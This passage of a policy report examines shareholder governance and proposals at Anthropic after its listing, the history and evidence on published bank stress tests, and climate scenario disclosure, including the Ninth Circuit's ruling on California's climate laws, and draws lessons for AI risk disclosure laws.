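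If fewer than three eligible co-founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A shareholders could then pass proposals on their own. The trust would still elect most of the directors, and because directors would serve staggered three-year terms, shareholders couldn't replace even the rest all at once.

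### Whether the trust or the courts can help

Anthropic's trust seems better placed than its shareholders to press for safety disclosure. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they can remove the directors they elect. But the trust doesn't run the company or vote on ordinary shareholder proposals, and thezvi notes that the co-founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. thezvi also thinks it still looks like a good general governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its chair runs a global health organisation, and the other three current trustees are a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

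Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. The board also has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to KSL. Public shareholders can read about these committees, but they can't make either one publish its findings.

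Founder control can also protect disclosure, because the co-founders can ignore an investor who cares mainly about revenue and wants the company to publish fewer alarming reports. What the public learns therefore depends on whether the co-founders favor disclosure.

Listing did strengthen one shareholder right. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to weigh the public's interests, but only if they own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2 per cent would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares, which a single pension fund could easily own.

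Winning such a case would be hard, since the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. But if a judge let the case go ahead, the shareholders could demand internal documents that they couldn't get through a Section 220 inspection. For someone who wants those documents, suing may be a better use of Anthropic shares than voting.

### What shareholder proposals ask for

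A shareholder proposal is usually only a request, which directors can decline even if a majority supports it. To use Rule 14a-8, a shareholder must have held $2,000 worth of shares for three years, $15,000 worth for two, or $25,000 worth for one. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading can't meet any of these requirements until November 2027. Their proposal probably couldn't go to a vote before the 2028 annual meeting.

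At companies with founder control, the published result can hide how outside shareholders voted. A 2025 proposal at Alphabet received 11.9 per cent of independent shareholders' votes but 4.5 per cent of all votes. If the insiders all opposed it, then:

*independent shareholders' part of all votes = 4.5% ÷ 11.9% ≈ 38%*

The proposal would have failed even if every independent shareholder had supported it. Most of them opposed it too, so founder control didn't change the outcome. But it may have affected whether Alphabet's critics could try again. If a proposal gets less than 5 per cent on its first vote, Rule 14a-8 lets the company leave out any proposal on substantially the same subject for the next three years. Alphabet could do this because the proposal got 4.5 per cent, whereas 11.9 per cent would have let its critics return the following year.

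The same could happen at Anthropic. If the co-founders cast the Class F share against a proposal, its supporters would need at least 10 per cent of the Class A votes to reach 5 per cent of the total vote.

Proposals can win much more support where each share has one vote. At Microsoft, about a fifth of the votes in December 2023 supported a request for a report on AI and misinformation. A year later, more than a third supported a request for a report on how the company obtains data for training AI. Neither request was about catastrophic risk.

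The newest proposals are about money. On 30 November 2026, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, announced proposals at four companies that are spending heavily on data centres. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes what it wants:

| Company | What the proposal asks for | Asks about catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Revenue from AI, and the revenue needed for a competitive return | No |
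| Alphabet | The same | No |
| Meta | The same | No |
| Oracle | The same | No |

SOC acknowledges that developers see significant and perhaps existential risks to society, but it asks about returns. That is sensible for pension funds, which have to look after their members' savings, and a board will find it hard to dismiss the question as political. The answers might also help people who worry about safety, because a company that needs a huge increase in revenue by a certain date has a strong reason to release models quickly. However, a company could answer the question fully without mentioning any dangerous capabilities.

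SOC also tried to influence Anthropic before it listed. On 21 October it asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, three of the banks handling the share sale, to postpone it, and on 10 November it urged investors to be cautious. The sale went ahead on schedule at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Investors can demand more information before they buy, but threatening not to buy gives them little leverage when many others want the shares.

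### Whether defeated proposals change anything

A defeated shareholder proposal can still be an early warning. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. Zuckerberg could outvote them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Because Meta paid as a result of the settlement rather than the votes, the case is poor evidence that losing votes changes a company's behaviour.

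Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan found in 2021 that large American companies voluntarily disclosed more about climate risk after shareholders filed environmental proposals. The effect was stronger when the shareholders were institutions such as pension funds. Counting successful votes would miss this effect, because a company may disclose information to avoid a confrontation, and shareholders often withdraw a proposal once they reach a deal.

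The effect would probably be smaller at Meta or Anthropic. Managers at an ordinary company have to consider that a proposal with 30 per cent support this year could win a majority next year, or that unhappy investors might vote against the directors. Founders who can't lose a vote have less reason to make a deal. They may still care about their reputation, and a developer that presents itself as responsible could be embarrassed if most of its independent shareholders asked for a stress test. But to judge how embarrassing a vote was, outsiders need to know how independent shareholders voted, and the official totals don't separate their votes from those of insiders.

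### The SEC's plan to end the rule

On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine when shareholders can make proposals, according to the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

The SEC mainly argues that it never had the power to make the rule. It says the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 doesn't authorise it to regulate shareholders' rights under state law, including any right to put a matter to a vote. The rule originated in the 1940s, and the SEC accepts that companies and shareholders have built their habits around it, but says "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority", as the National Law Review reports. It also argues that the original reasons for the rule have weakened, that its staff shouldn't have to interpret state law, and that the federal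 rule has kept states and companies from developing their own rules.

The argument for keeping the rule is mostly about cost. A retired teacher with $2,000 of shares can't afford to write to millions of other shareholders, but under the rule she can write a proposal of up to 500 words that the company prints. Without it, large funds could still pay for their own campaigns, but most small shareholders couldn't. Leaving the matter to companies' governing documents would also let managers influence the conditions under which shareholders may question them. These objections suggest that Congress should act if the SEC is right about its powers, but they don't rebut the SEC's legal argument, which a court may eventually have to settle.

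The SEC also wants to change how companies use proxies, which let someone else vote on a shareholder's behalf. Suppose a fund sends out its own voting papers with a proposal for a stress test, and a shareholder returns the company's papers, which don't include a vote on the proposal. Under the amended rule, the company could use that shareholder's votes against the proposal unless the shareholder had ticked a box to prevent it. The company would have to describe the proposal briefly and say how it intended to vote. Shareholders who don't read the papers closely could oppose a proposal they had never considered.

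The SEC has not finalized the plan. It gave the public 60 days after official publication to comment. The existing rule stays in force for the 2026–27 annual meeting season, so SOC can use it for its new proposals. But the rule may no longer exist for an Anthropic shareholder who has to wait until late 2027 to qualify.

At founder-controlled developers, abolishing shareholder proposals would mainly remove a way for shareholders to ask questions publicly, since they have little chance of winning a vote. Microsoft and Amazon have more to gain from abolition because their shareholders could outvote management.

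The effect would also vary by state. Texas, SpaceX's legal home, passed a law in 2025 that lets listed companies restrict proposals to shareholders who own $1 million or 3 per cent of the voting shares. Companies can also require those shareholders to seek support from holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. At a company that adopted these conditions, a shareholder with $25,000 of shares would need 40 times as much stock before the company had to put a proposal about the risks of xAI's models to a vote.

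## What did publishing bank stress tests achieve?

Shareholders can ask a company for a stress test, but a bank supervisor can order one and publish the results. American supervisors first did this in 2009, during a financial panic, when investors had stopped trusting banks' own accounts of their losses.

### How the test works

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce it, and a bank that runs out of capital can no longer repay everyone. Supervisors set the minimum well above zero because capital also reassures depositors and lets a bank keep lending in bad times, as the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explains.

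The supervisor chooses one adverse scenario for all the banks, such as a recession in which unemployment reaches 10 per cent and house prices fall by a quarter. Analysts estimate how much of each type of loan borrowers would fail to repay. They then calculate:

*capital after the scenario = capital before + earnings − losses*

The supervisor compares the result with the minimum and publishes it for each bank by name. In this example, both banks and all the figures are invented. Each bank has $500 billion in assets and must end with capital of at least 6 per cent of that, or $30 billion. (Real supervisors give riskier assets more weight.)

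| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital before | $50bn | $45bn |
| Earnings | $20bn | $15bn |
| Losses on mortgages (10%) | $30bn of $300bn | $10bn of $100bn |
| Losses on credit cards (20%) | $15bn of $75bn | $5bn of $25bn |
| Losses on business loans (5%) | None | $10bn of $200bn |
| Capital after | $25bn (5%) | $35bn (7%) |
| Result | $5bn short | Passes |

Bank A started with more capital and still fell short because it had lent so much to homeowners. But whoever chooses the scenario has a large influence on which banks pass. In a recession that hit businesses harder, mortgages might lose 5 per cent, credit cards 10 per cent and business loans 15 per cent. Bank A would then end with 9.5 per cent capital and Bank B with 4.5 per cent.

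### The American test of 2009

In February 2009, federal supervisors announced a test of the 19 largest American bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the country's banking system. In the adverse scenario, the economy would shrink by 3.3 per cent in 2009 and stay flat in 2010, house prices would fall another 22 per cent in 2009, and unemployment would rise to 8.9 per cent (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*).

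Each bank submitted an estimate of its losses. More than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks on the assessment, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech by US Federal Reserve chairman Bernanke (2009). They challenged optimistic assumptions and ran their own models on mortgage data that every bank had to supply in the same format. Because they examined all the banks at once, they could notice if one expected much smaller losses than its competitors on similar loans.

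On 7 May they announced that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over two years in the adverse scenario. Ten of the banks needed $185 billion more capital in total. These banks had already found $110 billion of this, mostly by raising it or signing contracts to do so, which left $75 billion. They had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out, and the Treasury promised to provide the capital if private investors wouldn't.

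The results were believable partly because supervisors had found more than half of the banks short of capital. Projected losses on loans averaged 9.1 per cent over two years, worse than in any two-year period since 1920, including the Great Depression. Outsiders could compare this with the International Monetary Fund's estimate of about 8 per cent. Supervisors had also published their methods two weeks before the results. The scenario itself was less extreme. Actual unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, higher than in the "adverse" scenario, though house prices fell much less than supervisors had assumed.

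The Treasury's promise also made it easier for supervisors to be honest, because announcing that a bank is short of money, with no way to make up the shortfall, encourages depositors to withdraw their money. The promise cost less than it might have. According to *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015), the ten banks and several others raised $100 billion in common equity, and only one bank used the Treasury's offer.

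### The European test of 2010

In July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Seven fell short by a total of €3.5 billion, although banking analysts had estimated a shortfall of up to €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. Ireland's two biggest banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, both passed, but by late November they were waiting for bailouts from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010).

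AIB had passed by only €352 million, according to The Irish Times. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the result assumed the bank would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. If all of that money counted towards the result, AIB would have failed if it had raised 5 per cent less than planned.

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated the test and cross-checked the results, but it relied on national supervisors, who had reasons not to embarrass their own countries' banks. The scenario included a fall in the value of government bonds, but supervisors applied those losses only to bonds that banks held for trading, not to the much larger amounts that banks planned to keep. This omission was serious because investors feared that year that governments such as Greece's might not repay their debts.

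Europe also had no equivalent of the US Treasury's promise. The Irish government backed Irish banks, but investors increasingly doubted that it could afford to, and in November it needed a rescue itself. Depositors and lenders had also been withdrawing money from Irish banks, a danger that the test didn't measure. The American test had left out this danger too, as Bernanke acknowledged, but investors had less reason to pull money from a bank that the Treasury had promised to support.

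### Whether investors learned anything new

Researchers often use an event study to find out whether an announcement gave investors new information. They estimate how a bank's shares normally move with the market and treat any other movement around the announcement as a reaction to it. Suppose a bank's shares usually rise by 1.2 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent. If the market rises by 2 per cent on the day of the results, researchers would expect the shares to rise by 2.4 per cent. If the shares rise by 5 per cent instead, the "abnormal return" is 2.6 per cent.

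Peristiani and colleagues studied the 18 banks in the 2009 test that had publicly traded shares, over the three days around the results, 6 to 8 May. Shares in banks with a capital gap rose abnormally, which is consistent with the total gap of $75 billion being smaller than the $100 billion to $200 billion that analysts had expected. After the researchers allowed for each bank's expected gap, banks with larger gaps had lower returns. The cost of insuring against a default by a bank with a gap fell by 59 basis points relative to the cost for other banks, equivalent to $59,000 a year on $10 million of debt.

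*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan 2011) concludes that banks are neither "black boxes" nor "open books". Investors had mostly worked out which banks were short of capital before the announcement, but not by how much. This is good evidence that supervisors gave investors new information, though the study covered only 18 banks and inferred the capital gaps investors expected from share prices in February.

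The effect of the information is harder to separate from the effect of the government's support. Over three days in February, Bernanke told Congress that the government wouldn't use the test to nationalise banks, and the Treasury explained the terms on which it would provide capital. In those three days, before anyone had seen a result, the cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt fell by 29 to 45 basis points relative to the others. Investors evidently cared a great deal about what the government would do with the results, as well as about the results themselves.

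Flannery and colleagues looked at nine announcements between 2009 and 2015. Some banks do better than investors expect and others do worse, so their share-price movements can cancel out in an average. The researchers therefore also measured the size of each movement, whether up or down, from the day before an announcement to the day after:

| Over three days | Tested banks | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
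| Average abnormal return | 0.87% | 0.76% |
| Average size of abnormal return, up or down | 2.75% | 2.38% |

The tested banks' share prices moved significantly more than usual on seven of the nine dates. The untested banks' share prices reacted too, presumably because investors learned something about the whole industry. The difference of 0.37 percentage points between the two groups is statistically significant but small. After 2009, the cost of insuring the tested banks' debt hardly reacted.

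Investors seem to have treated stress test results as news about whether a bank would survive, as well as about its dividends. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), in *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, could test this because the Federal Reserve used to publish results in two stages. The first stage had no direct consequences for a bank, while in the second, about a week later, the Federal Reserve could block dividends. Between 2013 and 2019, better results in the first stage raised banks' share prices and reduced the cost of insuring their debt.

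Later European tests also seem to have been informative. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2022) compared banks' results with their abnormal share returns. The relationship was weak the day before publication but much stronger the day after, when it was statistically significant for every test studied. In contrast, Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, found that the effect of American tests on average returns faded after 2009 and that the European test of 2011 had a significantly negative effect. They suggest that how supervisors govern a test can matter more to investors than its technical design, which fits the contrast between 2009 and 2010.

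A change in share prices shows that investors changed their minds, but not that they were right to. AIB's shares, for example, rose by as much as 5.4 per cent after it passed the 2010 test. A better check is to compare the projections with banks' later losses, and Guerrieri and Modugno cite research finding that the two matched relatively well in later European tests. Many of these researchers worked for the central banks that ran the tests. Their methods are standard and public, but they may judge their employer's work less harshly than outsiders would.

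### Arguments against publishing everything

Publishing stress test results can do harm even when the results are accurate. One of several objections Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra raised in 2014 is that banks may arrange their business to pass the test instead of becoming safer. For example, if a bank learns that the supervisor's model underestimates losses on office buildings, it can lend more against offices and appear safer while taking more risk. If every bank does this, a fall in office prices could hurt all of them at once.

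The results of a known test may also become predictable. Guerrieri and Modugno mention research that found results were highly correlated from year to year and from bank to bank. If investors can guess the results, they learn little from publication. Investors may also stop doing their own research and rely on the supervisor, who would then lose a useful source of independent opinion.

The most difficult objection is that a bad result can start a run, in which lenders and depositors all try to get their money out at once. Goldstein and Yaron Leitner analysed when it might be better not to disclose results. In a simplified version of their argument, with invented numbers, four banks are worth $12 billion, $12 billion, $10 billion and $8 billion. Each must raise $10 billion from investors to survive, and will offer all its assets in exchange. Investors who can't tell the banks apart will pay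 the average value, $10.5 billion, so all four survive. If the supervisor reveals each bank's value, the fourth bank can raise only $8 billion and fails.

Silence stops working when the banks are weaker. If they are worth $12 billion, $10 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion, the average is $8 billion and nobody can raise enough. Full disclosure saves the first two banks. But if the supervisor announces only that the fourth bank has failed, the remaining three have an average value of $10 billion and all of them survive:

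| What the supervisor reveals | Survivors when the average is $10.5bn | Survivors when the average is $8bn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Each bank's value | 3 | 2 |
| Only that the fourth bank failed | 3 | 3 |

This is a good argument for disclosure in a crisis and a weaker one for publishing every detail. However, it works only if investors know that the banks that passed include a weak one and trust that the supervisor has removed the worst. Two of the banks that passed in July 2010 needed a rescue by November, which gave investors good reason to doubt that. A supervisor who hides weak banks among strong ones may also struggle to persuade anyone the next time.

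Flannery and colleagues looked for some of these harms in the United States and found little sign of them. Stock analysts kept covering the tested banks, and their forecasts got no worse. Banks didn't significantly change their mix of loans after the results or lend less to each other. But most of these tests took place in fairly calm years, so they provide little evidence about bank runs. The researchers also saw only totals for each type of loan, so they wouldn't have noticed if a bank had replaced safe office loans with riskier ones that the test treated the same way.

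### The Federal Reserve's plan to publish its models

For years the Federal Reserve described its models in general terms but didn't publish them in full, partly to make it harder for banks to tailor themselves to the test. Banks reasonably objected, because the results help determine how much capital they must hold. In December 2024, banking associations sued the Federal Reserve over the lack of public comment.

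In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve invited public comment on its models and proposed changes to them. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized that year's scenarios with few changes after a similar consultation. It kept banks' existing stress-related capital requirements until 2027, when it expects to calculate new ones with models that take the comments into account.

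The 2026 test therefore went ahead with much less at stake. In the severe scenario, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, less than in recent years (Federal Reserve, 2026). The scenario was in some ways more severe than the previous year's, because the Federal Reserve designs the test to be harder after years of strong growth (American Banker, 2026).

Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes, and no bank should have to meet a requirement that it can't examine. But banks have the most money to spend on studying the models, and the most to gain from learning where the models are too lenient. The Federal Reserve can make that knowledge less useful to banks by changing the scenario every year, though this helps less if it publishes the scenario early enough for banks to adjust.

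### What AI lacks

Supervisors can compare banks because losses and capital are both amounts of money. In 2009 they also had an accepted minimum, because existing rules counted a bank as well capitalised if one common measure of its capital was at least 6 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. AI has no agreed measure of this kind. The American states' definition of a catastrophe doesn't specify how much protection is enough, and there is no agreed minimum against which to compare Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk.

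Historical data on serious AI harms are also scarce. In 2009, bank supervisors could compare their projected losses with almost 90 years of records and estimate mortgage losses from borrowers' credit scores and the size of their loans. AI developers have enough conversations to measure common misbehaviour, such as harassment, but very few cases of agents breaking into other organisations' computers and none of the catastrophes that worry people most. A new model may also behave differently from earlier ones.

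Bank supervisors had their own models and access to confidential data, so they didn't have to accept a bank's estimate. They could also act on what they found, and in later tests they could stop a bank from paying dividends. According to Guerrieri and Modugno, press reports often attribute the resignation of Citigroup's chief executive in 2012 to the Federal Reserve's objection to the bank's plans. The European Union's AI Office comes closest to having these powers, but developers still write their own scenarios. California's AI law doesn't give the state's Office of Emergency Services the power to run its own tests.

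Problems found by a stress test are also harder to fix at an AI developer than at a bank. A bank short of capital can sell shares, and in 2009 the Treasury could provide the money if nobody bought them. The same would work for a developer short of cash, so a test of a developer's finances could copy much of the method used for banks. But if a test showed that a developer couldn't contain its model, more money might not fix the problem within six months, and the regulator would need the power to stop the company from running the model in the meantime.

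## What did climate scenario disclosure achieve?

Bank supervisors write the scenario and publish each bank's result. In climate reporting, companies at first chose their own scenarios and described the results in their own words. AI developers mostly work this way now, and climate reporting has gone on long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects.

### What the Task Force asked for

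The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015, with Michael Bloomberg as chairman. In the letter presenting its final report, TCFD (2017) said that investors struggled to tell which companies climate change threatened most and which had prepared for it.

The Task Force recommended 11 disclosures in four areas: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The most demanding, under strategy, asks a company to describe how resilient its strategy is under different climate scenarios, "including a 2°C or lower scenario" (quoted in Ravenel, 2020). The Task Force also suggested two or three other scenarios, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TCFD Report Will Shape Future Expectations for Climate-Related Financial Disclosures*.

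A company needs several scenarios because different ones hurt different businesses. Keeping warming below 2°C would be good for most people but could ruin an oil company, since governments would have to restrict its products. A much hotter world would be worse for a company with factories on a flood plain.

Take an invented cement maker that earns €400 million a year and emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It expects to recover 70 per cent of any carbon price from its customers and to bear the other 30 per cent itself. It also has a plan that would cut its emissions to 6 million tonnes, at a cost of €70 million a year. For each scenario it calculates:

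*profit = €400m − (emissions × carbon price × 30%) − weather damage − cost of the plan*

| | Warming below 2°C | Warming of about 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price per tonne | €100 | €20 |
| Weather damage per year | €20m | €50m |
| Profit without the plan | €80m | €290m |
| Profit with the plan | €130m | €244m |

Investors could see from this table that the plan protects the company if governments act on climate change and costs it money if they don't. But the company could instead write only that its strategy is resilient under all the scenarios it considered, and investors would learn almost nothing.

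Even the full table depends heavily on how much of the carbon price the company expects to recover. If it expected to recover 90 per cent, its profit in the first scenario would be €280 million without the plan and €250 million with it, so the plan would look like a waste of money. Two cement makers with identical factories could therefore publish opposite conclusions, and readers would need to see their assumptions to know why.

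### What companies disclosed

The Task Force published its last status report in October 2023. By then, 97 of the world's 100 largest companies had declared support for its recommendations, reported in line with them, or both, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TCFD 2023 status report* (2023).

Despite this support, few companies disclosed everything. According to Leggieri (2023) in *The TCFD in 2022*, the report analysed 1,365 large companies. Ninety per cent made at least one of the 11 disclosures, but only 4 per cent, or about 55 companies, made all 11, the same percentage as a year earlier. Companies were least likely to disclose their resilience under different scenarios, and many blamed the difficulty of the task, according to the summary *TCFD 2023 Final Status Report and Next Steps*. The most common disclosure, which 71 per cent of companies made, concerned the metrics they used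 to assess climate risks and opportunities.

Scenario analysis is difficult. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges in its guidance that scenarios explore only a limited range of uncertainty and that companies can struggle to get climate data at the right scale. But a company might also skip the analysis because it expects an unwelcome answer, and a count of disclosures doesn't distinguish between these reasons or measure the quality of the answers. According to FM magazine's *Engagement, consistency key to bridging climate reporting gaps*, an earlier review found that most companies gave no information about specific scenarios, which makes comparing them close to impossible.

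Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke trained a language model, ClimateBert, to recognise text that matched the Task Force's recommendations, then ran it on reports from companies that had declared their support. In 2022 they concluded that this support was mostly "cheap talk" and that companies reported mainly information that was less material. A text classifier can show that a subject is missing from a report, but not whether the company hid an analysis or never did one.

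In a study published in 2023, Emirhan Ilhan, Philipp Krueger, Zacharias Sautner and Laura Starks surveyed institutional investors and found strong demand for climate information. This is weaker evidence than the share-price studies of bank stress tests, because demand for disclosure in general doesn't show that anyone revalued a company based on its scenarios. A narrative with no named scenario or figures also gives an analyst nothing to put into a valuation.

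### From guidance to law, and partly back

By October 2023, every member jurisdiction of the Financial Stability Board had introduced requirements, guidance or expectations on climate disclosure, or had taken steps to do so (Financial Stability Board (2023)). The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes reporting standards that countries can choose to adopt, issued its climate standard in June 2023. It then took over the Task Force's job of monitoring companies' progress (ESG Today, *TCFD Report Finds Sharp Increase in Company Disclosure of Climate Risks* (2023)).

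The ISSB standard requires companies to use scenario analysis to assess their resilience. It lets them match the effort to their skills and resources, and it doesn't prescribe a scenario. When a country adopts the standard, more companies do the analysis, but their results may still be hard to compare.

Britain began requiring companies to report in line with the Task Force's recommendations in stages from 2021, starting with large listed companies, which could omit a disclosure if they explained why. Since April 2022, British law has also required many large companies, including some private ones, to analyse their resilience under different climate scenarios. The European Union's broader directive on sustainability reporting would have covered about 50,000 companies. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million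 in turnover, which exempted most of those 50,000.

The American rule never took effect. The SEC adopted it in March 2024 and suspended it the following month while a court considered challenges. In March 2025 the SEC voted to stop defending the rule, and on 29 May 2026 it proposed to repeal it. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC now believes it never had the power to adopt the rule and that the costs outweighed the value of the information to investors. The general disclosure rules still require companies to disclose material climate risks. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants disclosure duties to avoid "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior", according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

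*NCLA Tells SEC* (2026), a statement by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which sued over the rule, makes the more specific objection that companies would have had to guess what regulations governments might impose, how consumers would respond and how courts would rule. This is a fair complaint about a rule that asks for predictions, but it has less force when somebody else sets the scenario. The cement maker can calculate how a carbon price of €100 would affect its profit without predicting whether the price will reach that level, though it would still have to guess how its customers would react.

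### Emissions fell after companies had to report them

The best evidence that climate disclosure changed what companies did comes from a different British requirement. Since 2013, listed companies in Britain have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and co-authors compared these companies with similar European ones that had no such duty. Both groups ran plants in the EU's emissions trading system, which measured emissions before and after 2013, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what companies chose to report. Their method, called difference-in-differences, amounts to:

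*effect = change at British companies − change at other European companies*

Downar and co-authors found in 2021 that British companies reduced their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the comparison companies, with no significant change in their gross margins. This estimate is the difference between the two groups' reductions. If British companies had cut their emissions by 12 per cent and the others by 4 per cent (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 8 percentage points.

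The comparison may be misleading because Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations at about the same time, in 2013. Still, it is much stronger evidence than a survey or a count of reports. The result is a little surprising because much of the plant-level data was already in a public register. Requiring each company to add up its emissions and publish the total under its own name may have mattered more than revealing new facts.

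But these companies published their measured emissions, so the result doesn't show that describing a strategy under a 2°C scenario reduces emissions.

### California and the right not to speak

That distinction now matters in court. California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue, whether listed or private, to publish a report on climate-related financial risk every two years. SB 261 uses the Task Force's framework, which includes scenario analysis.

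SB 261 would apply to about 2,675 companies, according to a court estimate reported in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). No company has had to publish a report under it yet. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and in November 2025, about six weeks before the first deadline, the Ninth Circuit blocked enforcement while it considered their appeal. California's regulator then invited companies to submit reports voluntarily, according to the law firm Greenberg Glusker's *Reporting In Limbo* (2025).

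The business groups argue that the laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. When the government compels commercial speech, such as a warning on a product, courts require only that it have a substantial interest and that the law directly advance that interest. For most other compelled speech, courts apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. The government's interest must be compelling, and the law must restrict speech no more than necessary.

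On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the laws' requirements deserve different treatment:

| What a company must disclose | How the court classified it | Evidence that disclosure cuts emissions | Result for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys (SB 253) | Commercial speech | Studies showing cuts of about 7% to 8% | Allowed |
| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others (SB 253) | Non-commercial speech | None in the record | Likely unconstitutional |
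| Climate-related financial risks and responses to them (SB 261) | Non-commercial speech | Insufficient | Likely unconstitutional |

According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority thought a company's own emissions figures "function like product warnings in capital markets". They are facts about the company that bear on whether to invest in it. A risk report under SB 261 requires much more judgement. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, a company would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should influence its business. The majority saw this as forcing companies to express value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject.

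The court also thought that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly. The Task Force's record casts doubt on the first option, since after six years of encouragement, companies were still less likely to disclose resilience than anything else it recommended. Direct regulation would restrict speech less but could cost companies far more. The lack of evidence that risk reports change anything is a harder problem for California, and solving it would require better studies.

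The district court had let both laws stand as regulations of commercial speech, but Judge Mark Bennett, who partly dissented on appeal, would have blocked all of SB 253. In his view, emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026).

The ruling is preliminary and decides only what California can enforce while the case continues. The district court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain valid without the part on suppliers and customers. The full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could also hear the case.

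### What the ruling could mean for AI laws

Nine days later, a Ninth Circuit panel heard xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The judges cited the climate ruling and appeared sceptical of xAI's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Like a company's own emissions figures, a summary of training data describes something the company has already done.

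California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires both kinds of information. That a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks is a fact about the developer's own product, while an assessment of whether the model could contribute to 50 deaths is a prediction, and the likelihood of such disasters is politically contested. A developer could use the climate ruling to challenge the duty to publish assessments. The state could answer that an assessment concerns the safety of a product the developer is releasing, so it is more closely tied to a sale than a cement maker's views on future climate policy are. The state's argument seems stronger, but no court has settled the question.

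A legislature that wanted to reduce its legal risk could ask for more test results and fewer opinions. It could also have the state do the testing. The Ninth Circuit named state-generated estimates as a less burdensome alternative to making companies report their suppliers' emissions. If a state laboratory tested a model and published the results, the developer wouldn't have to say anything, but the laboratory would need staff and access that California doesn't have now.

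### How AI differs from climate

Saeri and colleagues compare AI risk disclosure with climate reporting in their study of which AI risks large companies acknowledge. The comparison is weakest for emissions, where the climate evidence is strongest, because AI risks have no common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, so a company can add up its tonnes and investors can compare the total with last year's or a competitor's. There is no similar way to add the risk from a model that helps with a biological weapon to the risk from an agent that breaks into a statistics portal. Computing power is measurable, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it.

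Counting incidents would also give developers a reason not to look for them. A developer that reports fewer incidents may have stopped looking, and one that never searched its records could truthfully report that it knew of none. Emissions figures are less prone to this problem, because a company that reports fewer tonnes of emissions has usually emitted less, provided someone checks the figures. An incident count would be useful only alongside an account of how much activity the developer monitored and how thoroughly it searched.

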